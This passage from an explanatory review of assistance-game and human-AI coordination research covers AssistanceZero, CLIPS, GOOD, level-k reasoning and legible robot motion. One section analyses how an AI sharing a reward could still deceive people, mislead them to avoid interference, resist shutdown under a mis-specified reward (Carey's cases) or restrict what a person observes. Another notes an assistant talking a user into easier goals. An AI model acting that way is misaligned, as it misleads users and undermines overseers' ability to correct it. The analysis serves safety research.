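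Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a *tree search*, which tries out many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The AssistanceZero network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the AI.
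- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of every move. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero predicts both. At each simulated step, the search picks an AI action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, then draws a human action from the human-action head. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. For example, if an empty location has an 80% chance of being stone in the blueprint and a 20% chance of being air, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the search reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before,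 it uses the value head to estimate the reward from that point on. The agent runs 100 simulations per move in training and favours the actions the search tried most often.

After each batch of games, the policy head learns to imitate the search, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The goal head learns from the actual blueprint and the fourth head from the person's actual moves, both of which the training program records. The goal head therefore gets a training signal at every step, even when the AI has received no reward. It tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so an extra term in the training objective keeps its predictions from changing too quickly.

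With the same cloned partner, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the partner needed 158 block actions instead of the 200 it needed alone. Turning off the search after training did not change the score, so the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

#### Eight models of the person

The AI still had to work with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained with PPO and AlphaZero to build well. Three were clones, trained to imitate five people who had played 18 recorded games. One clone learned from the nine games in which people built alone, one from the nine in which they had a human helper, and one from all 18. The last three models used piKL, a tree search that favours higher-scoring actions while staying close to what a clone would do.

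| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone (lower is better) | Share of house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Three clones | 1.89 to 2.13 | 30% to 41% |
| Three piKL models | 1.98 to 2.25 | 66% to 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained only for reward built too fast and predicted people badly. The clones predicted individual actions well, but their errors accumulated over a game and they fell far behind real builders. The piKL models predicted nearly as well and built at close to human speed. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with piKL partners generally did best, and those trained with reward-only partners did worst.

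The piKL models plan as if the AI will do nothing, a limitation that matters for teaching. A simulated person therefore never leaves a wall for the AI to finish, and never places a block to make the plan clearer, unless the clone has learned such habits from games with a human helper.

#### Results in simulation and with people

The final assistant was trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games. In simulation it built 26% of the house and saved the simulated person about 65 of 245 block actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted the builder's next action and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other started from this model and was then trained to imitate the human helper in the recordings. Each built about 3% of the house or less and saved about five actions.

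In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

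The ratings differ enough that sixteen people are sufficient to show that the assistant helped. The study is weaker evidence about how assistance games compare with the way companies train chatbots. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine games of expert help to learn from, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns from people's judgments of its answers. They considered that method hard to apply to this game because a single step to the left or right is difficult to rate.

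### Reading actions and instructions together

People usually tell a helper something about what they want, but their instructions are often ambiguous. Someone who says "Can you pass me the red key?" in a room with three red keys expects the helper to work out which one they need from the door they are walking towards. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from a person's words and actions.

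CLIPS models the person as someone who makes a plan for *both* players, follows their own half of it, and sometimes mentions part of it aloud. For each possible goal $g$, the program computes an approximately rational joint plan $\pi$. It then asks how likely the observed actions $a_t^{\text{person}}$ and words $u_t$ would be under that plan:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a_t^{\text{person}} \mid s_t, \pi).$$

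This simplified form leaves out how the state changes and whether the person chooses to speak. To score the words, CLIPS lists short commands that would summarise the plan, such as "hand over key 2, which is red". For each command, a language model then estimates how likely a person who meant it would be to use the observed sentence.

The formula contains the person's actions but not the AI's, although the joint plan covers both. Suppose the AI should fetch a key under goal A and wait under goal B, and it has waited because it was unsure of the goal. If it counted its own waiting as evidence about the plan, it would conclude that the goal is probably B and that the person doesn't need its help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevent this by treating the AI's actions as interventions from outside the person's plan, which carry no information about what the person wants.

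CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible. In one test, the person asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one because it works for either goal.

The tests used 30 puzzles with doors, keys and four gems, and 25 household problems such as laying a table. In one household problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives, and the AI has to work out that it needs three of each.

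| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, gem puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the gem puzzles, plans based on words alone took 1.26 times as long as CLIPS's plans, and those based on actions alone took 1.68 times as long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed 100 people 15 puzzles each, and their average judgments about the goal correlated at 0.93 with those of CLIPS. GPT-4V, a language model now several generations old, did badly on the same puzzles.

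These people judged recorded scenes and did not play with the system. The tests used a simulated partner who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do, so they may overstate how quickly CLIPS helps. The program also has to consider every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems but not for $10^{400}$ houses. Its rule for choosing actions leaves out the value of learning more about the goal, so it would not count the extra point gained by watching in the example with goals A and B.

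### Goals that people write as they go

AssistanceZero and CLIPS require someone to define the possible goals before the game starts. In a conversation, a person might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) handles this with an *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a set of free-text goals, $\{\theta_t^i\}$, that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals satisfied.

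Exact inference over every possible sentence is infeasible, so Ma and colleagues built GOOD, a system that approximates it with language models. After each exchange, a model proposes new sets of goals and removes sets that no longer fit. In one version, the model compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A win adds 2 to a set's win count $\alpha$, a loss adds 2 to its loss count $\beta$, and ties add smaller amounts. The program scores each set by $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so three wins and one loss give 0.75. It acts on sets with a high score and a low variance, and can keep talking to the person about the rest.

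That variance is a poor measure of how much the person has revealed. It falls with more comparisons, even if they all concern the same short sentence from the user. A set of goals can therefore look certain because a language model has judged it many times.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included rephrasings of the right answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while prompting a model alone succeeded between 56% and 63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods. Ranking candidates thus seems to be easier than generating them, and it can't identify the right goal if that goal isn't among the candidates.

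In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. The users were simulated, and language models scored the results. In a smaller check, human raters ranked the methods in much the same order. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that its beliefs settle on the right answer.

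If a person's goals can change and the AI's words affect which ones they adopt, the AI may satisfy more goals by talking them into wanting a plain sponge cake than by helping them make a difficult vanilla cake. This can't happen in a standard assistance game, because the person's goal $\theta$ stays fixed.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest another way to apply assistance games to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model that knows the task would judge the result. The score would cover the whole conversation, so asking a clarifying question could raise it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a very similar training method, in which a language model extracts the hidden goals from records of real conversations. It also points out that the simulated user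 is the assistant's training environment, so any difference between the simulator and real users affects what the assistant learns.

### Guarantees for repeated assistance

Neither AssistanceZero nor GOOD comes with a proof that the AI will end up helping well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such guarantees for efficient algorithms, in a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and takes an action. The AI sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

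Suppose the person wants tea in 50 of 100 rounds, coffee in 30 and juice in 20, and can signal only by ringing a bell once or twice each round. A correct drink earns 1 point. The best code uses one signal for tea and the other for coffee, which earns 80 points. The two players have to find a good code by trial and error, without discussing it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned and what the players did earn:

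$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_{\text{person}},\, \pi_{\text{AI}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_{\text{AI}}; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_{\text{person}}^{(t)}, \pi_{\text{AI}}^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

Their algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. In the drinks example, this guarantees about 51 points per 100 rounds in the long run, minus the points lost while learning. Over 16 times as many rounds, the total loss rises about eightfold, so the loss per round halves. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the person announce a change of plan through a sequence of actions, regret grows only as about $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

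The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. Once the AI has a fixed response to each signal, the person can pick the signal that gives the best result, so the hard part is choosing a good menu of signals and responses. Each addition to the menu helps less when the menu already has more on it, and efficient algorithms can reach 63% of the best value on problems with this property. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more here unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

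Learning works because the person's algorithm computes a plan for both players and rarely changes it, while the AI's algorithm adjusts quickly to whatever currently earns reward. The proof assumes that the person runs this algorithm, but real people don't. The AI also sees the reward after each round, whereas AssistanceZero never sees it while playing with a person. Preferences may vary from round to round but must not depend on what happened earlier in the game, so the guarantee doesn't cover an AI whose behaviour changes what the person wants.

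Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, show that an AI can help without seeing any reward and without ever working out the goal. Their helper sees only the person's actions. It commits to a simple rule for responding to them, waits while the person adapts, and then starts a new rule from wherever the two have ended up. With $x$ for the person's action and $u$ for the helper's, the rule in round $k$ is

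$$u = u_{k-1} + \nu_k L_k (x - x_{k-1}),$$

where $L_k$ is a direction that the helper picks at random and $\nu_k$ sets how strongly it responds.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the person's hidden cost is $x^2 + (u-2)^2$ and both start at 0, where the cost is 4. The helper first copies the person, so $u = x$. The person's best choice is now $x = 1$, which lowers the cost to 2. Next the helper moves opposite to the person, so $u = 2 - x$. The person returns to $x = 0$, which moves the helper to $u = 2$ and lowers the cost to 0. A person who optimises properly can't end a round worse off, because staying put keeps the helper in place too.

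Isa (2026) gives the conditions for convergence in a poster on the same work. The cost must be smooth and must not flatten out before its minimum, and the helper must try directions suitable for reducing it. Under these conditions, the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by how erratically the person adapts. Experiments with 80 people, ten for each of eight starting points, showed consistent convergence. The method suits devices such as an exoskeleton, whose wearer can feel effort and adjust to it over many steps. It is harder to apply to building a house, where someone has to remove a misplaced wall to correct the mistake.

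### Whether a shared reward removes the incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive that exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback. An AI that trains on people's ratings can gain by making bad work look good. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's goal, $\theta$, so a house that only looks finished earns nothing extra. The argument is sound in principle, but the Minecraft experiments don't test it, because both players see every block and can't talk to each other.

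*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that in its version of the game, a person who reports their choices to the AI before play always does best by reporting honestly, because the AI will use the report on their behalf. Honesty is less clearly defined when the person can communicate only through actions. In the office-supply game, for example, the person with $\theta = 0.49$ does best by making one of each item, although two staples would be worth slightly more to them.

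The claim about the AI holds only if training scores the AI on the true outcome. This was easy in Minecraft, where the program could compare the house with the blueprint. A language model that judges a conversation may be given the user's exact goal and still accept a false statement that the code works. For this case, Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be less incentive to deceive, and they suggest scoring coding assistants on tests that the user can't see.

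The AI's list of possible goals must also include the real one. If the list contains only A and B and the person wants C, no amount of evidence will raise the probability of C above zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove an AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey's cases concern shutdown, but the same kind of error could affect honesty. An AI that is certain of the wrong goal expects a higher score if the person doesn't interfere, and misleading the person is one way to prevent interference.

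Even when the AI has the right goal, the reward has to cover everything the person cares about, including not being lied to. Suppose the Minecraft players could talk, and people built faster when they thought time was running out. A false warning would earn points sooner, and the reward gives early points more weight. The blueprint doesn't cover honesty, so the lie wouldn't lower the score. Sharing a reward removes the AI's reason to deceive for a separate goal of its own, but it doesn't rule out deception that raises the shared score.

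The argument is weaker still when each player sees only part of the situation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an AI with exactly the same reward as the person sometimes does best by limiting what the person can observe. They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Someone who has just started working with an AI doesn't know its policy and has to guess it from what the AI does.

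## Planning around what the person thinks the AI will do

People guess what an AI will do from the way it moves, and they change their own plans to fit. An AI partner that can predict those guesses can use them when it chooses its next move. But the person may also be predicting what the AI expects, and the AI may predict that in turn, so the reasoning has no obvious place to stop. Economists use a simple model called *level-k reasoning* to describe where people do stop.

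A level-0 player ignores the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose two cooks need to use different pots, and pot A is nearer to both. A level-0 cook goes to A. A level-1 cook expects the other to be at A and goes to B. A level-2 cook expects the other to be at B and goes to A.

A level-1 cook therefore works well with a level-0 or level-2 cook. But two level-1 cooks both end up at B, and a level-2 cook paired with a level-0 cook both end up at A. Reasoning one step further can make the team worse off if the other player doesn't reason as far as expected.

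All the higher levels depend on what level 0 does, and researchers define level 0 differently. Gill and Rosokha (2026) assume in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* that level-0 players pick a strategy at random. Yu and colleagues, who devised the fire example, train their level-0 player on recordings of real people.

### A simulated person who reads the AI's moves

The main experiments use an 8 by 8 grid. The person and the AI each have their own star and triangle, which the other can't reach. The team scores if both players reach the same shape, and gets nothing if they reach different shapes or bump into each other. They move at the same time, for at most 20 moves, and can't talk. Neither shape is better in itself, so the problem is to agree on one.

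The *behavioural level-0* model is a clone of the kind described earlier, a neural network that predicts a person's next move from the current layout. It represents someone who moves toward a goal, with human mistakes, without considering the AI's plans. The standard level-0 player would instead take the shortest path.

The *behavioural level-1* model represents a person who watches the AI and assumes that it moves like a behavioural level-0 player, or in other words like another person who isn't thinking about their teammate. After each move, this person updates a belief $B$ about the AI's goal $g$:

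$$B(g \mid (s,a)_{1:t}) \propto \lambda(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)\,P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}).$$

This is the goal inference rule given earlier, with the person as the observer and $\lambda(g)$ as the starting probability of each goal. The last factor, the probability that the game reaches state $s_i$ after the previous move, is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect the belief. The way the person expects the AI to move, $\pi$, now comes from the clone.

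An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the AI takes a step toward its star. A person who expects the AI to play perfectly might give this step a probability of 0.95 if the AI wants the star and 0.05 if it wants the triangle. Starting from even odds, that person is 95% sure after one step that the AI wants the star. A person who expects the AI to wander as people do might give the step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. That person is 60% sure after one step, 84% sure after four, and more than 95% sure only after eight. An AI that assumed it was playing with the first person when it was playing with the second would expect its partner to understand its goal long before they did.

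### How Belief-AI learns

Yu and colleagues train their agents with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that failed to learn in the hidden-blueprint Minecraft game. In this small grid it works. They compare three designs that differ only in who the AI practises with:

- The self-play agent practises with itself.
- Behavior-AI practises with the behavioural level-0 clone.
- Belief-AI practises with the behavioural level-1 person, who infers the AI's goal and acts on the result.

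Behavior-AI is thus a level-1 reasoner, because it responds to someone who ignores it, and Belief-AI is a level-2 reasoner. Belief-AI only has to learn which moves score well with a partner who is forming beliefs about its goal, so the training doesn't require it to store an explicit second-order belief.

All three agents have the same reward, which includes nothing for being understood. If the partner ignores the AI, an early step toward the star doesn't affect where the partner goes, so Behavior-AI does best by working out which shape the partner is heading for and following. If the partner watches the AI, the same step makes the partner more likely to choose the star. Belief-AI can use this when the star is the quicker choice for the team, or when the partner hasn't decided yet. Its training favours moves for their effect on the partner's behaviour, which fits the definition of steering.

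### How people move

In the first experiment, Yu and colleagues collected data for the clone by hiring 190 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play 30 games each with a programmed partner. The instructions told the players which goal to go for, so they had little reason to think about their partner's plans except to avoid a collision. Their recorded moves are therefore a reasonable basis for a level-0 model.

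The clone learned from about 136,000 moves by 152 of the workers. It correctly predicted 79% of the moves made by 19 other workers, compared with 45% when assuming that people take the shortest path.

Some of this gap may come from players choosing a different, equally short path rather than from mistakes. On an open grid, someone who has to go three squares up and three squares right can take 20 different shortest paths, so a model that picks one of them will often mispredict a perfectly efficient player. In a smaller version of the study, 200 people navigated a 6 by 6 grid with walls and a single goal. The shortest-path assumption predicted 71% of their moves, and the clone predicted 84%.

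But the players weren't efficient. Even though they knew which goal to reach, they reached the same shape in only 55% of games, collided in about 16%, and ended at different shapes in about 26%. Some of the workers may not have been paying much attention. If so, the clone learned their inattention along with ordinary human error, and the belief model built on it describes a person who expects the AI to be inattentive too.

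### How well people read an AI

In the second experiment, 300 other workers watched instead of playing. Each saw 30 scenes of four to eight moves and had to say which of two goals a player was heading for, earning three cents for each correct answer. Yu and colleagues randomly divided the workers into four groups, each shown a different AI policy's moves.

Two of the policies were not designed to make their goals easy to read. One took the shortest path and the other moved like the clone. People guessed their goals correctly only about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A shortest path can be hard to read because, if both goals are up and to the right, its first few moves often suit either one.

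The other two policies earned a bonus during training for moves that a simulated observer would associate with the right goal. The first assumed an observer who expects shortest paths, and the second assumed one who expects human-like moves. People guessed the goals of both more accurately than those of the ordinary policies, and they did best by a wide margin with the second. A similar experiment on the smaller grid, with 400 people, also favoured the observer who expects human-like moves. These results support the belief model indirectly, because the AI used it to choose clearer moves and people did find them clearer.

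The bonus was proportional to $\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$, the log of the probability that a player with goal $g$ makes the move. Taken literally, this rewards moves that are typical of the goal, which don't always distinguish it from the alternative. For example, a move with probability 0.8 under both goals gives an observer no information about which goal the player has. It still earns a larger bonus than a move with probability 0.6 under the true goal and 0.1 under the other, which would raise the observer's belief in the true goal from 50% to 86%. A bonus based on the observer's updated belief might have produced even clearer moves.

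Yu and colleagues also tested the belief model more directly, and the results were weaker. They had 200 people each guess the goal behind 25 recorded sequences of moves on the smaller grid, and checked whether the models could predict the guesses.

| Prediction of people's guesses | Share of guesses matched | Average log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard level-1: people expect shortest paths | 49.8% | 0.93 |
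| Behavioural level-1: people expect human-like moves | 57.6% | 0.75 |
| People always guess the true goal | 59.4% | 0.66 |

The standard model predicted people's guesses no better than chance. The behavioural model did better, but assuming that people always guess right matched slightly more guesses and needs no model of their reasoning. The behavioural model favoured the goal people guessed more often than not, but it was overconfident. Its log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 (using natural logarithms) that a model would score by giving each goal 50% every time.

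People's guesses were so noisy that no model could have matched many of them. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the belief equation accurately describes what any one person is thinking.

### Playing together

In the third experiment, nobody told the players which goal to choose. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 400 workers to one of five AI partners. These were the self-play agent, Behavior-AI, Belief-AI, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play and an agent trained by maximum-entropy training, the last two each trained with a pool of eight artificial partners. Each person played 30 games after three practice games and earned five cents for every game in which both players reached the same shape.

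Belief-AI scored significantly higher than the other four. Behavior-AI scored higher than the self-play agent but not significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, so training with a clone of real people had no clear advantage over training with a pool of artificial partners. Belief-AI's improvement came from training with a partner who responds to the AI. An earlier version of the study, with 200 people and three designs, found the same order. So did an experiment with 300 people on the smaller grid, where players moved in separate mazes and could not collide.

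Simulated games show where the advantage comes from. The table gives the average team reward over 10,000 random layouts for each AI partner paired with each of three simulated people.

| Simulated person | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Behavior-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone that ignores the AI's intentions | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
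| Clone that infers the AI's intentions | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

When the person infers intentions, Belief-AI scores 0.77 and Behavior-AI 0.66. When the person doesn't, Belief-AI scores 0.58, below Behavior-AI's 0.63. Belief-AI sometimes heads for a goal assuming the person will notice, and loses the game when they don't. The simulation left out layouts where a player's two goals were fewer than three squares apart, to give the players time to read each other's intentions. Leaving out these layouts probably helped Belief-AI.

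These figures imply how common attentive people have to be. Suppose a share $f$ of people infer intentions in the way the model assumes and the rest ignore the AI. Using unrounded scores, Belief-AI gains 0.110 over Behavior-AI with the attentive people and loses 0.058 with the others, so it is the better partner when

$$f > \frac{0.058}{0.110 + 0.058} \approx 0.34.$$

Belief-AI was much riskier on the smaller grid. It scored 0.78 against Behavior-AI's 0.73 when the simulated person inferred intentions, but 0.46 against 0.76 when they didn't. By the same calculation, about 85% of people would have to infer intentions for Belief-AI to match Behavior-AI on average. Belief-AI still did significantly better with real people on this grid.

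This is hard to reconcile with people reading intentions barely better than chance. Belief-AI may be easier to read than the players in the recordings, who were people making no effort to be understood. A player can also keep watching and change course, while an observer must answer after seeing a few moves.

Alternatively, real people might react to the AI in ways that have little to do with Bayes' rule, such as simply going wherever their partner seems to be going. Belief-AI would benefit from this habit as well, because the simulated person it trained with also tends to follow. Yu and colleagues found that a clone predicts people better when its input includes both players' past moves. Such a clone might learn to follow the AI without any explicit model of beliefs. An agent trained with it would be a useful comparison, but the five designs didn't include one.

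The setting also limits how far the result applies to other tasks. Each player had two goals, the AI could reveal its choice by walking, and a game lasted at most 20 moves. Someone who watches an AI edit a report or search a database may see nothing comparable to a step toward a star. The participants across all the experiments were 1,990 online workers, paid about $14 an hour on average. Two thirds were men, and 91% reported having a bachelor's or graduate degree. The share of moves the clone predicted correctly fell from 79% in the first experiment to 73% in the third, even though the grid stayed the same and only the instructions and partners changed.

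### How far the reasoning should go

Belief-AI stops at level 2, but Yu and colleagues note that their method could continue to higher levels, starting with an AI that responds to a level-2 person. The example with the two cooks suggests that a higher level is useful only with the right partner, and recent work on language models supports this.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents and fixed how many steps each one reasons about its partner. They call this number the *order* of the agent's theory of mind, and it works like the level in level-k reasoning. In their simplest test, two agents each choose A or B in each of 15 rounds. They earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, and each sees what the other chose in the previous round.

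Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B. Two order-0 agents therefore both switch, match again, and both switch back. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A, and two order-1 agents stay there forever. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as an order-0 agent does. To stop matching, one agent has to switch while the other stays, which happens only when one agent's order is odd and the other's is even.

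The experimental results matched this prediction. Pairs of agents whose orders differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0. The pattern was similar in two games where agents had to get past each other on a grid, and in a version of Overcooked with a symmetrical kitchen.

| Task | Orders that differ by one | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing different options (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 |
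| Crossing a grid (steps, limit 30) | About 6 | 23 to 30 |
| Crossing a narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7 to 8 | About 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

The simulation scores of Belief-AI and Behavior-AI follow the same pattern, but less strongly. Behavior-AI (level 1) scored higher than Belief-AI (level 2) with the level-0 person and lower with the level-1 person. A mismatch does less harm in the star and triangle game because the players move gradually and can correct a wrong guess, whereas agents that choose between A and B commit at once.

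Order also matters less when there is more than one good answer. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game, so that two of the three choices would work whatever the partner did, and made the language model's output more random. Mismatched pairs then earned between 41 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In practice, working out a partner's order is most valuable when only one combination of moves will work, as in a doorway.

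### Estimating the partner's level

An AI could try to find out how many levels deep its partner reasons. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that keeps three hypotheses about its partner, one for each order of reasoning from 0 to 2. Each hypothesis predicts the partner's next move. The agent responds to one of the predictions, sees what the partner does, and counts the wrong predictions.

They tried two rules for choosing the prediction. *Follow-the-Leader* uses the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes so far. *Hedge* starts all hypotheses with equal weights and multiplies a hypothesis's weight by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, each time it predicts wrongly. It then chooses a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Both rules worked well with partners of a fixed order. In the game with A and B, Follow-the-Leader earned 75 points with order-0 and order-2 partners and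 70 with order-1 partners, a loss of one round.

Two adaptive agents that both used Follow-the-Leader earned nothing because they saw mirror-image evidence and changed their estimates at the same time, much as the two order-0 agents switched together. Two Hedge agents earned 68 points when they remembered only the last round, because their random choices soon stopped them from changing in unison. People adapt too, so an AI that adapts quickly to a person could have the same problem. The learning algorithms for repeated assistance games avoid it by having the person's side change rarely while the AI's side adjusts quickly, but a real person may change more often.

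In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also paired agents of different kinds, including a simple planner and an agent trained with a population of partners. The adaptive agents finished in 48 and 49 steps on average. The population-trained agent averaged 49 with the same mix of partners, so it did about as well without explicitly estimating anyone's reasoning. The adaptive agents mostly classified the planner and the population-trained agent as order 0.

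A partner may not reason in neat steps. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a language model to predict a compressed version of its partner's reasoning, without assigning the partner an order. In their Overcooked tests, this training raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 4.2 for Mu and colleagues' method and 23 when the agent could read its partner's actual thoughts. Knowing the partner's order therefore gave less than a fifth of the improvement that reading its thoughts did.

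Neither of these studies involved people, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about applying their results to people. It argues that a language model keeps to one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game, while human play is spread over several levels. Making the model's output more random scatters its choices around that level but does not reproduce the human mixture. An adaptive agent that needs a few rounds to identify a steady partner may never settle on the right estimate for a person who keeps changing.

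### What is known about people's levels

The human evidence comes from other kinds of task. Callaghan and colleagues tested second-order beliefs with people who taught an AI a rule for sorting cards. The useful depths of reasoning in this task were zero and two. A first-order learner would estimate what the teacher believes the rule is, but the teacher always knows the rule, so this estimate adds nothing to the learner's own guess. A second-order learner estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows, and the teacher can be wrong about that. In a study that analysed 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards when the learner used this estimate to decide what feedback to give.

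The right depth thus depends partly on who knows what. In the card task, the person's mistaken belief was about the learner's knowledge, and in the star and triangle game it was about where the AI was going. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. Callaghan and colleagues' program tracks the nested beliefs but doesn't search for the best long-term plan given them, because that problem quickly becomes intractable.

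Gill and Rosokha measured levels directly in a mixed-motive game. They had 394 students play 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before each repeated game, each student chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, the students also reported which strategies they thought others would choose.

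These reports mattered because the choices alone were ambiguous. A student might always defect because they expect others to choose at random, which is level-1 reasoning, or because they expect others to always defect, which is level-2 reasoning. Using both choices and beliefs, Gill and Rosokha classified a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2. An AI partner that observes only actions faces the same ambiguity. This does no harm while both kinds of person act alike, but the AI may predict their actions wrongly when the situation changes and they act differently.

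Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level 2 than level 1. The students as a group also moved from level 1 toward level 2 between the first game and the last. People may behave differently when they share a reward, but both findings are evidence against using one fixed level for everyone.

Belief-AI's main assumption is that people's beliefs about the AI work the same way from the first game to the last. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail as people get used to an AI. The simulated person always expects the AI to move like someone who isn't thinking about their teammate, but Belief-AI doesn't move like that. After 30 games, an observant player might realise that it is trying to lead. They could then follow it sooner, which would help the team, or decide that an AI this responsive will give way if they keep heading for their own shape.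 In the second case, if Belief-AI still expects the person to follow, the two will head for different shapes until one gives in.

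## Making the AI's intentions and knowledge clear to the person

Such a standoff is less likely if the person can tell early on where the AI is heading. Robotics researchers distinguish *predictable* motion, which is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that the two can conflict and tested this with people.

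Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between motion that people expect and motion that makes a robot's goal clear to a difference in handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand and take more care over a note that someone else has to read. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect a straight reach, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either bottle. Swinging out to the right is less expected but shows sooner that the arm is reaching for the bottle on the right.

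### The formulas

Both definitions use a cost $C[\xi]$, which measures how inefficient a path $\xi$ looks to the observer. The most predictable path from the start $S$ to the goal $G$ is the one with the lowest cost:

$$\xi_{\text{predictable}} = \arg\min_{\xi:\, S\to G} C[\xi].$$

Legibility depends on the opposite inference, from motion to goal. Dragan and Srinivasa use the goal inference rule given earlier, with the path so far as the evidence. When the robot has moved from $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's belief is

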